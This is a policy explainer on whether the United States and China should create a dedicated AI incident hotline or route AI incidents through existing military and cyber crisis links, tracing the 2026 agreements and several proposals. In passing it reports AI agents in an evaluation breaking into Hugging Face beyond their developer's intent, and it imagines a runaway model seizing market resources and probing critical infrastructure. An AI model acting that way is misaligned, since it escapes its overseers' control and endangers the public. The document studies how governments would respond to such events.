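# A Dedicated AI Hotline or Existing Military and Cyber Crisis Links

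## What crisis links do states already have, and which AI incidents would need one?

A crisis link is a standing arrangement that lets one government reach another quickly when something goes wrong. The best known is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war and showed how slowly ordinary diplomatic messages moved. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) repeats a story from Anatoly Dobrynin, then the Soviet ambassador in Washington, who recalled that the embassy gave its telegrams to a runner and could only hope that he went straight to the Western Union office. Governments have since added telephone lines between defense ministries, offices that exchange notices about missile launches, and directories of officials who deal with cyberattacks.

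Governments set up their existing military and cyber crisis links without artificial intelligence in mind. AI systems now help run weapons, write software and search for weaknesses in computer networks, and a failure in one country can do damage in another within minutes. An official in one country may then need to tell an official in the other what has happened, over a line both governments agreed on beforehand. Governments can build a new line for AI or extend the ones they have.

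The question is most urgent for the United States and China, which lead in the most capable ("frontier") AI models. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to establish a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described it as a plan, according to *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (EconoTimes).

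### The existing links

A leaders' hotline connects the offices of two heads of state or government, with staff at each end who maintain the line and take messages to the leader. The 1963 US–Soviet line carried written messages by telegraph, which gave each side time to read carefully before answering, as Freeman and McFarland note in *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026). The US–Chinese line of 1998 is a secure telephone.

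A military hotline serves a similar purpose at a lower level, connecting defense ministries, chiefs of staff, or the commanders of forces that operate near each other, usually by voice and sometimes by video. An officer can use it to explain a movement or an accident before the other side draws its own conclusion.

A nuclear risk reduction center (NRRC) is an office that exchanges written messages with its foreign counterparts. Duty officers staff it around the clock and use fixed formats for notifications, such as those sent ahead of a ballistic missile launch. The United States and the Soviet Union created the first pair under a 1987 agreement. According to Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, the American center is part of the State Department, and its deputy director is a serving senior military officer, traditionally from the Air Force. The Russian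 center is part of the defense ministry.

A cyber point of contact is an official or office that a state names for other states to reach about a cyber incident. States typically name a diplomat in the foreign ministry and a specialist in the national computer emergency response team (CERT), the technical body that handles a country's cyber incidents. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) keeps a list of these contacts for its members, and the United Nations opened a global list in 2024. The contacts email or telephone each other.

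The United States and China have four standing arrangements of their own. The table lists them, with the nearest US–Russian equivalent beside each.

| US–China link | Owner | Purpose | Nearest US–Russian link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential line, 1998 | Offices of the two leaders | Secure voice contact between presidents | Direct Communications Link, 1963, in writing |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), 1998 | The two defense ministries and their armed forces | Regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 |
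| Defense Telephone Link (DTL), 2008 | US Department of Defense and China's Ministry of National Defense | Voice calls between senior defense officials, with video since 2015 | Lines between commands for particular conflicts, such as Syria from 2015 |
| Cybercrime hotline, 2016 | The agencies behind the two countries' cybercrime dialogue: the US Justice and Homeland Security departments and China's Ministry of Public Security | Urgent contact about cybercrime and related matters | White House–Kremlin voice line for cyber crises, 2013 |
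| None | None | None | Nuclear risk reduction centers, 1987 |

Unlike the other links with China, the MMCA has no line. It gives the two militaries scheduled meetings and a set of people who know each other. Freeman and McFarland note that, besides using the DTL for telephone calls, the two sides chose it to carry information under a 2014 understanding in which they agreed to notify each other of major military activities. This arrangement is the closest the United States and China have come to the kind of notice that Washington and Moscow exchange through their NRRCs.

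Freeman and McFarland write that Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times during the Cold War, but that Beijing has rarely used its links with Washington during a crisis.

### What counts as an AI incident

This section uses the definition of an AI incident from Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They define it as a single, bounded event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused or compromised. The result must endanger life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response.

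The word "endangers" in that definition means that a government need not wait for deaths or wreckage before it sends a message. But the definition also requires an urgent, large-scale response, which excludes most of what people ordinarily call AI incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident more broadly, as any event that harmed or could have harmed individuals, property or the environment. That breadth suits a domestic reporting system, where regulators want to learn from small failures, but it would generate too many reports for a crisis link between two governments. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such events, already held thousands of entries when Ruhl wrote in 2024.

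Elmgren and Koh also exclude problems that build up slowly, such as model drift, in which a system's performance declines as the world becomes less like its training data. Drift can do real damage over a year, but it requires steady repair, and an emergency call would not help.

Elmgren and Koh would also keep clearly hostile acts by a state off the channel and handle them through other mechanisms. They would exclude attribution (saying who was responsible) and intelligence exchange altogether. These limits are harder to apply. A state's AI-driven attack on a power grid still fits their definition of an incident, since it is a misuse of AI that endangers life and property, but in the first hour the victim may have no way to tell a state's attack from a criminal gang's. Officials would probably have to send or answer some messages before they knew whether the subject belonged on the channel.

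A definition also does not settle who will notice the event. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, argue that thresholds for international escalation work only if it is clear what data each party has at each stage of an incident. A government cannot pass on information that its own companies have not given it. California's SB 53 now requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include the theft of model weights and events involving loss of control, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. Elmgren and Koh still consider domestic reporting underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start work on a channel without waiting for that reporting to mature.

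### Four kinds of incident

Incidents differ in the domain they touch, and the domain largely decides which existing link would be the natural one to use.

The most familiar case is the failure of a military system. Ruhl imagines an American autonomous craft in the South China Sea that malfunctions or loses contact with the rest of its swarm. The US military would want to tell the People's Liberation Army quickly that nobody had ordered the craft's actions, since Chinese officers would have little reason to assume this on their own. An official who described an unofficial US–Chinese dialogue on AI to DefenseScoop (2024) said that the other side would typically see such an incident as intentional, and that to prove it was an accident, a military needs to have already done a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency.

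AI errors can affect military operations even when no autonomous weapon is involved, as a near miss in the spring of 2026 shows. During the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East, acting on an intelligence report that it carried components for a nuclear weapons program. Aircraft were already in the air. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), which relays an investigation by CNN, traces the report to an analyst at a special operations command who had asked a chatbot to assess the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard report, which circulated through the military. Officials caught the mistake shortly before the boarding. If the boarding had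 gone ahead, Washington would have had to convince Beijing quickly that it resulted from a chatbot's error.

The second kind of incident is an AI-driven cyberattack, such as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IAPS describes this as the first known case of an AI system acting outside its developer's intentions, finding a target by itself and carrying out an attack from start to finish. Although both companies are American, the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing (Tsinghua CISS) has cited the episode as a reason for sustained communication between the United States and China.

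Loss of control of a civilian model means that an AI system outside the armed forces is doing something its developer cannot stop. In Ruhl's scenario, a leading laboratory in a third country has trained a very advanced system, which starts to accumulate resources on the world's stock markets and tries to get into systems connected to critical infrastructure. China learns of this first and wants to alert the United States, and the two may have only minutes to act together. The armed forces are not involved, and the people who understand the model work for a company that neither government controls. This category overlaps with cyberattacks, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were also out of their developer's control for a time.

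The remaining kind of incident is the theft of model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, without the developer's safeguards if they choose. Elmgren and Koh give the example of thieves without state backing who steal weights that then spread across global networks beyond anyone's control. A warning could help another government look for copies on servers in its territory or prepare for attacks that use the model. But governments may be slower to send this warning than any other, because they would be admitting that a domestic company had lost one of its most valuable assets to thieves.

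The industry analyst Paul Triolo, whom Brookings quoted in July 2026, wants the two governments to define red lines on cyber operations, military escalation, model theft, use by non-state actors and biosecurity. A model that helped someone make a pathogen would certainly meet Elmgren and Koh's definition. But foreign governments would first see an outbreak of disease, and states already report those to the World Health Organization through national contact points.

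### The options and the tests

Two governments that want to be able to warn each other of such incidents have three options. One is a new channel used only for AI incidents, with its own contacts and procedures. Elmgren and Koh propose a voluntary channel of this type, through which civilian agencies would share only technical facts.

Another is to agree to use existing links for AI incidents. Ruhl would accept either a new line or such an agreement, and cites the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 as a precedent. That agreement added nuclear weapons accidents to the matters that Washington and Moscow would discuss over their eight-year-old hotline. It also covered advance warning of planned missile launches. An AI version would name the incidents that each side agrees to report and the line it will use.

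The third option combines a new dialogue with existing military links. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue that would agree on definitions, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The two militaries would adapt the MMCA, the DTL and their regular policy talks to deal with military AI "in the physical world". The defense ministries would then handle an incident such as a stray drone, and the new dialogue would handle one such as a stolen model.

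Elmgren and Koh identify gaps in today's US–Chinese channels in four areas: speed, expertise, agreed procedures, and the ability to survive worsening relations. These four areas can serve as tests for comparing the options.

A warning has to travel quickly all the way from the person who detects the incident to the foreign official who can act on it. Elmgren and Koh report that a call on the DTL requires 48 hours' notice, which is far too long if a swarm is already off course. Domestic reporting can also cause delays. GCSP notes that New York's RAISE Act gives developers about 72 hours to report a serious incident, so even a government with an instant line to Beijing might not learn of the incident for three days.

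Expertise means that the people at both ends can describe what is happening and judge how serious it is. A duty officer who reads missile notifications every week may not know how to interpret a message saying that a model has copied itself to an outside server. Much of the US government's knowledge of such matters is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its main technical contact with AI developers, which evaluates some frontier models before release.

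Agreed procedures are the definitions, thresholds and message formats that both sides have accepted in advance. IAPS recommends a standard text template for serious incidents, with examples of when to use it. Freeman and McFarland relay Ruhl's suggestion that a text-based hotline should let the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying. A junior official could then confirm that the warning had arrived without committing the government to anything.

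US–Chinese links have their worst reputation on survival, meaning whether they keep working when relations are tense. In 2023, China's defense minister refused a call over the Defense Telephone Link (DTL) after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon. Elmgren and Koh expect civilian agencies to be less exposed to this problem than military ones, although they concede that no channel between the two countries is immune.

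An arrangement can do well on one of these tests at the expense of another. Presidents have the authority to act at once, but they know little about model weights, and a call between them is a political event. Technical staff understand the message and attract less attention. But according to Freeman and McFarland, Chinese officials below the top leadership avoid speaking to Washington at all until the leadership has settled on a response, which can take days.

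## What have the United States and China agreed so far?

At a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Their militaries also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication. Neither government has said publicly how the two arrangements relate to each other.

### From Beijing to New York

In May 2026, after President Donald Trump visited Beijing, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House made no formal announcement at the time, but Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had more or less confirmed the dialogue in public remarks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue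 After Trump Visit*. In 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*.

Four months later, Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. He made the proposal on September 20 during trade consultations at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York, where he and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang. Bessent described the idea as a communication channel, well short of a treaty, and told reporters that more transparency between the two leading AI powers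 was "very important".

China disclosed little about the talks. Li called them "not bad" and confirmed that they had covered AI. Xinhua listed AI among the subjects, along with trade and investment, but did not mention the American proposal. Greer said that the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. China therefore had to judge the warning system without a concession on those controls, which Stanciuc describes as the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen.

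The United States had apparently considered asking for more. Nikkei had reported earlier in September that US officials planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. The laboratories do not appear in the AI commitments the two governments announced a few days later.

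None of the four senior negotiators in New York ran an armed force, a cyber agency or an AI regulator. The incident channel grew out of economic talks, which affects who will eventually be responsible for it.

### The two statements of September

Xi's state visit ran from September 23 to 25. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the presidents had finished their meetings without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list the next day, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

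The table compares the passages on AI. The American wording comes from the news agency Yonhap, which quoted the fact sheet in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

| | White House fact sheet | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
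| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The sentences match so closely that officials probably negotiated a common text, and each government then used its own name for the technology. Both governments also wrote of the "next" exchange, which suggests they already counted an earlier conversation, perhaps the one in New York, as part of the dialogue.

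The United States and China have agreed to little so far. They promised to establish a channel but did not commit to sending anything over it. The US–Soviet accidents agreement of 1971 named the events it covered, whereas the 2026 statements give no examples of such events. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to prompt a notification, or what kind of notification each side would give.

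The statements also leave the form of the channel open. Some commentators compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", but a "bilateral communication channel" could equally be a pair of email addresses or a list of duty officers. The verb "establish" suggests something new, so one could reasonably read the agreement as a choice for a separate AI channel. But the governments could also meet the agreement by naming AI contacts on an existing line.

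Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the United States was committed to talking but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A channel for warnings is compatible with that position, since a government can send a warning without accepting any limit on what it builds. Officials such as Kratsios might find detailed reporting duties harder to accept.

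### Does "super intelligence" change what a government would report?

According to the White House, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese ministry used "AI" throughout its English readout. The difference could matter because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed human abilities in almost every field. If a US official applied that meaning strictly, the channel would exclude most of the incidents described earlier, including the drone that loses contact with its swarm and the chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo.

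The administration does not seem to use the term that way. Trump has said that all US documents will adopt it because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times. That reason concerns only how the name sounds and does not narrow the range of systems. Bessent has also used "SI" for whatever technology armed forces employ in their decisions. Both governments therefore probably mean the same broad class of systems. Neither has published a definition, so this is an inference from how American officials talk, and an official who wanted to avoid an embarrassing disclosure could still claim the narrower meaning.

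The word "incident" will probably cause more trouble. In September Bessent proposed a threshold of national security events, but neither government repeated it in its statement. Elmgren and Koh's definition depends instead on danger to life or property. If an AI system spread through hospital computers and disrupted treatment, it would endanger life, but a government might treat it as a health or policing matter and send no warning. A government might also call a failed attempt to steal model weights a national security event even though it put nobody in danger. A national security threshold would therefore leave much to the judgment of the government that has to admit the incident.

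It is also unclear whose models the channel covers. Bessent wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving "its models", according to the summary in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Read literally, this means each government would report only on systems from its own country. That would exclude Ruhl's case of a runaway model in a third country, and also a Chinese warning to Washington about an American model found on Chinese servers. Bessent may not have intended so strict a limit.

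### A separate track for the militaries

The AI channel appears in the seventh of eight numbered items in the Chinese readout. In a separate paragraph below the list, the ministry wrote that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The same sentence covers the search for the remains of missing American servicemembers. The Associated Press reported the AI channel and the memorandum together, and attributed the memorandum to the Chinese statement, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

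US and Chinese defense officials held the fourth meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on November 2 and 3. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the People's Liberation Army's office for international military cooperation. They discussed "additional channels" for managing crises and ways to communicate quickly, according to the US account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Chinese defense ministry spokesperson Chen Xi said on November 13 that the two sides had discussed carrying out what the presidents had agreed and avoiding miscalculation, according to the bilingual statement in Xinhua's *【双语】国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026). Neither account mentions AI or a signing.

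The memorandum was still unfinished two days later. The *South China Morning Post*, citing unnamed sources, reported that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing negotiations and that the two sides were trying to reach an agreement before the presidents met in Shenzhen. A Russian-language item relayed that report on November 15 (Церковный (2026), in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*). If the sources are right, Washington was at least partly responsible for the delay, although Beijing is usually seen as the reluctant side in military communication.

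The split leaves it unclear where military AI incidents belong, since neither government has assigned them to either track. The phrase "AI incidents" and Bessent's threshold of national security events are both broad enough to include Ruhl's example of an American craft that malfunctions in the South China Sea. But the craft belongs to the navy, the people who know what went wrong are military personnel, and the two militaries are negotiating their own arrangements for this kind of encounter. The defense ministries would therefore probably handle the case themselves, and the AI channel would serve mainly for civilian models.

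If it is correct, the new AI channel would do little to help with the kind of accident most likely to bring the two armed forces into contact. A warning about the stray craft would still have to go through the slow DTL, unless the memorandum improves on it. This division of labor would resemble the one Godek and Elmgren recommended, but their plan required the militaries to adapt their links to AI, and there is no sign in the public accounts of the November talks that they have started.

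### What was unsettled in mid-November

Bessent returned to the subject on November 10 in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. His only comment on incidents was that the governments had agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious ones, according to a *Straits Times* report reprinted as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

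A week later, four practical matters remained open:

- **Staffing.** Neither government had named the office that would send and receive alerts, or indicated whether anyone would be on duty at night.
- **Threshold.** Bessent spoke of "serious incidents" in November, having spoken of national security events in September. China had not publicly endorsed either test.
- **Response time.** No public statement set a deadline for sending a first warning or for acknowledging one.
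- **Follow-up.** Officials had not explained what would happen after an alert, such as whether the recipient could ask questions or expect a later report on the cause.

The gaps cover nearly everything that determines whether a warning arrives in time. For example, a channel without a duty officer would be slower than the military telephone line it was supposed to improve on. Such gaps are unsurprising less than two months after a summit, and officials may have settled some of them privately.

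### What Shenzhen added

Trump and Xi met on November 19 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed a definition, so the meeting did not resolve the ambiguity in the September statements.

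The most specific result concerned the use of AI in war. Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Reuters reported the interview in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). By his account, this understanding is much broader than the 2024 one, which covered only nuclear weapons.

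The presidents' agreement limits how each side uses AI, but it does not oblige either to tell the other when something goes wrong. It may also make some warnings harder to send. If a military's autonomous craft opened fire by itself, that military would want to explain that nobody had ordered the attack, but doing so might seem to admit that it had broken the agreement. Whether it had would depend largely on what counts as a "major" operation, which Bessent did not define.

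Reuters' report of the interview mentions neither the incident channel nor the military memorandum. It is also unclear whether officials held the promised November dialogue as a separate meeting. Yonhap had suggested in September that the "next exchange" referred to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent's speech is consistent with that. The presidents could renew the commitment to a channel when they met, but they would be unlikely to work out duty rosters and message formats. There is no public evidence that the Shenzhen meeting settled any of the four open matters, or that the militaries signed their memorandum there.

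Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the presidents held hands and spoke warmly, while their disputes over AI chips and export controls continued. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. In the same CNBC interview, Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. Such attacks are an obvious subject for an incident channel, but Bessent cited them to argue that an American lead was the best defense. The presidents are next scheduled to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

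## Who wants a separate AI channel, who would use existing links, and why?

When the United States and China agreed to set up an AI incident channel, they did not specify whether they would build a new line or use an existing one. Researchers had already argued for each option, and a US senator proposed a new line two weeks after the summit. Some supporters of a separate channel want civilian agencies to run it, and at least one wants the armed forces to run it.

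Most of these ideas are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that rivals take to communicate better and keep accidents from escalating. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, counts the agreed channel among them. The channel would not restrain innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and it has no means of enforcement or verification.

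These limits make a channel easier to accept, because an incident channel doesn't require constraints on either country's AI, and people who disagree about such constraints can still agree on a line for emergencies. R Street is a free-market think tank that opposes enforceable limits on American AI. Its *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels but warns that talks can drift toward such limits, since the naval treaty of the 1920s and the ban on biological weapons also began as conversations. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom Brookings quoted in July 2026, wanted safety agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American AI.

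### A new line for AI incidents

Elmgren and Koh make the most detailed case for a separate channel. They wrote after the Beijing summit of May 2026, before the governments had agreed to any incident channel, and they call their recommendations provisional. They argue that the leaders' hotline, the DTL and contacts between embassies have gaps in speed, expertise, agreed procedures and resilience.

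Their alternative would be bilateral, because the two countries lead in frontier AI and each additional member would bring its own political aims. Officials would use it only for technical information about incidents, but they would also exchange messages regularly when nothing was wrong, so that staff at both ends knew the procedures before an emergency. Both governments would commit to keeping the channel open by recognizing it formally, investing in it over the long term and providing for its renewal. Neither would gain an advantage over the other or take on an enforceable duty, and each would decide for itself when to send something.

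The channel would cover dangers both governments share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, misuse or theft by groups without state backing, and accidental cross-border effects. Civilian agencies would run it, for instance the State Department and CAISI in the United States and the foreign ministry and the CAC in China.

If thieves spread stolen model weights across servers in a dozen countries, a bilateral link would let Washington and Beijing warn each other, but they would have to reach everyone else by other means. Elmgren and Koh would leave room for more members to join later.

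Elmgren and Koh also propose three tiers that would determine when officials use the channel and how it works in each case. Their preview does not describe each tier, but it draws on the work of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, which separates information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Information sharing is continuous and takes place between people who have a working relationship. Its purpose is collective learning and prevention, according to slides from a May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). An incident report follows a specific event that meets set criteria, and it usually goes one way, from a company to an authority. Elmgren and Koh prefer the word "notification" because "reporting" suggests a regulatory duty and their channel is voluntary.

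If their tiers follow the same pattern, officials would exchange routine information in quiet periods, send a notification after a serious event, and stay in touch while each government dealt with the consequences. The threshold for a notification would be less of a problem, since an official unsure whether an event was serious enough could mention it in the routine exchange. A joint response would be harder to fit into a channel meant only for communication.

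Some Americans worry that Beijing would demand something in return for taking part, as it has done with earlier arrangements. Elmgren and Koh answer that neither side can use the channel as leverage if both feel they need it about equally, and they see signs that both are starting to feel that need. In the United States, Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model appears to have pushed the Trump administration toward closer oversight of frontier AI. In China, the 2025 national emergency response plan put AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. The September agreement gives their argument some support, since China accepted a channel even though the talks in New York had excluded export controls on chips. Beijing could still demand more when the two sides negotiate the details.

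Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants a secure channel with China modeled on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026). The two countries would use it if a major malfunction, a loss of control over an autonomous system or another serious incident threatened either country's security. This is close to the threshold of national security events that Bessent described in September. The comparison with the Moscow hotline suggests that the channel would connect leaders. IANS does not mention the routine exchanges that Elmgren and Koh consider essential.

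Cantwell links the channel to domestic rules through a proposed six-point framework, which would require independent audits of advanced models before release, continuous testing and the reporting of serious failures. Mandatory reporting could shorten domestic delays in warning Beijing.

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for American Progress published shortly before the September talks, recommends an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns, though it acknowledges that such phones have a mixed history between the two countries. Officials could use the phone to raise concerns as they develop, before any harm had happened. The report also calls on the two governments to define a "genuine security threat", a phrase from a Chinese state television post that contrasted such threats with mere technological competition. The report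 intends this definition for decisions about slowing AI development, but it could also help officials decide when to call.

The same report suggests that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face attack and take questions. Such a briefing would let both sides practice for using a channel without the pressure of a live emergency. Each side would learn what the other wants to know after an AI incident and how much its own agencies and companies are willing to disclose.

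Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai also wants a separate AI line, but between the two militaries. *Advancing human control of military AI*, published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, presents a Chinese view of the problem from Jiang and an American one from Brookings' Melanie Sisson. Both have taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. According to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026), Jiang fears that one country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Over a hotline, a government could explain that an operation was accidental or unauthorized, or that it was still investigating.

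A call on any hotline, new or existing, can help only if retaliation waits for a human decision, because it cannot interrupt an exchange of attacks that computers complete in seconds. Sisson's proposal would create such a pause in the gravest cases by giving only humans the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang also wants red lines that keep AI from attacking nuclear command systems by itself.

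Jiang's plan also shows a weakness in the civilian one. A civilian regulator could not explain a secret military cyber operation and might not know about it, and a defense ministry would know little about a model that escaped from a company. Supporters of a separate AI channel therefore have to choose which of these cases it is mainly for, or accept two channels. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals by Jiang and Sisson.

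### Putting AI on the existing lines

Ruhl would accept either a new AI line or an agreement to use the existing ones. Ruhl hopes that either would also help build a shared habit of using hotlines in other crises, and sees China's record of ignoring calls as a reason to work harder on that habit.

The agreement Ruhl has in mind could cover more than incidents. The 1971 accidents agreement covered planned missile launches, and an AI version could similarly require each government to give advance notice of major training runs and the deployment of new military systems that use AI. These notices would be much harder to obtain than incident reports. A company may regard the timing of a training run as a commercial secret, and an armed force has reason not to reveal a new weapon. A requirement to give advance notice would also look more like the binding commitments that R Street warns against.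 Governments could adopt only the clause on incidents.

Extending an existing link saves a good deal of work. The equipment is in place, staff are already assigned to answer calls, and the two governments do not have to negotiate over who will own and pay for a new institution. An official who has just learned of a crisis, and does not yet know whether AI caused it, can use the link that officials would use anyway. Operators have already practiced on the line while handling other emergencies, and regular use helps them notice when something is not working.

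The value of these advantages depends on the link. A new message format for AI would be a fairly small addition to the work of the American and Russian NRRCs, but Washington and Beijing share no such centers. They would gain much less from extending the DTL, because calls on it require advance notice.

Using an existing military line can also make a message seem more alarming than intended. If the Pentagon called China's defense ministry about AI model weights stolen from an American company, the Chinese officers might wonder why the military was involved and look for a hidden threat. The same facts would probably cause less alarm if they came from a technical agency.

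Existing links suit military AI better. In *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler call military AI the most tractable AI issue between the United States and China because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation. They propose that the two presidents endorse a set of principles and order the newly revived military talks to work out the details. The talks should cover, for example, an AI system that launches a cyberattack against the wrong target and a collision between the two countries' autonomous ships. Officers who already meet to discuss encounters between crewed ships could discuss such a collision with little change to their agenda, but the misdirected cyberattack would require people with different knowledge.

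This approach has older support in both the US and China. Ruhl notes that the US National Security Commission on AI suggested an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, has also cited the 1972 agreement as a model for managing the risks of US-China competition.

After the May summit, Xi said that the two countries should make good use of their political, diplomatic and military communication channels. Elmgren and Koh take this as a possible sign that China is becoming more open to such links. But Xi was apparently talking about existing channels, so his remark supports extending those at least as well as it supports creating a new one.

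### A new dialogue beside the military links

Godek and Elmgren would add a standing dialogue, called the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue, to the military links. Officials would use it to work on definitions, notification procedures and reviews, and to exchange routine information about risks, incidents and each country's AI rules.

A coordinating group with several subgroups would lead the dialogue, and the two governments would introduce the parts in phases. Appointed representatives would head it, as they did in the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, an earlier series of high-level talks between the two countries. The subgroups would cover military and civilian matters and include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. The plan therefore gives companies a role that the September statements do not. This would help if an incident involved a commercial model,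 though companies might speak less freely in front of foreign competitors or officials.

The plan leaves physical accidents, such as a stray drone, to the defense ministries, but is less clear about military AI outside the physical world. Jiang's automated cyber exchange would involve both armed forces but no ships or aircraft, so it seems to belong to one of the new subgroups.

Godek and Elmgren chose the MMCA as their model because it shows that the two countries can sustain a dialogue when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in it. But Beijing suspended the MMCA meetings, along with other exchanges, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. The working group met in April 2024 for the first time since December 2021, as The Washington Times (2024) reported, and met again in Hawaii in 2026, according to The Star's *US and China hold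 ‘candid’ maritime military safety talks in Hawaii* (2026). A dialogue that stops for more than two years can still help the two sides understand each other over a decade, but it can't help an official who needs an answer while it is suspended.

The dialogue would also need a channel for notifications, since a committee that meets on a schedule cannot receive a warning between meetings. The channel that Elmgren and Koh propose could serve this purpose. They suggest that incident notification could be part of a standing dialogue or run alongside it, so the two plans, which share Elmgren as an author, are compatible.

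The regular meetings would matter even if nobody ever sent an urgent message, and people who disagree about the line largely agree on this. The full title of the September article by Kelly and colleagues includes the phrase "Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking". Ruhl also wants the two sides to use their links before a crisis, as do Elmgren and Koh.

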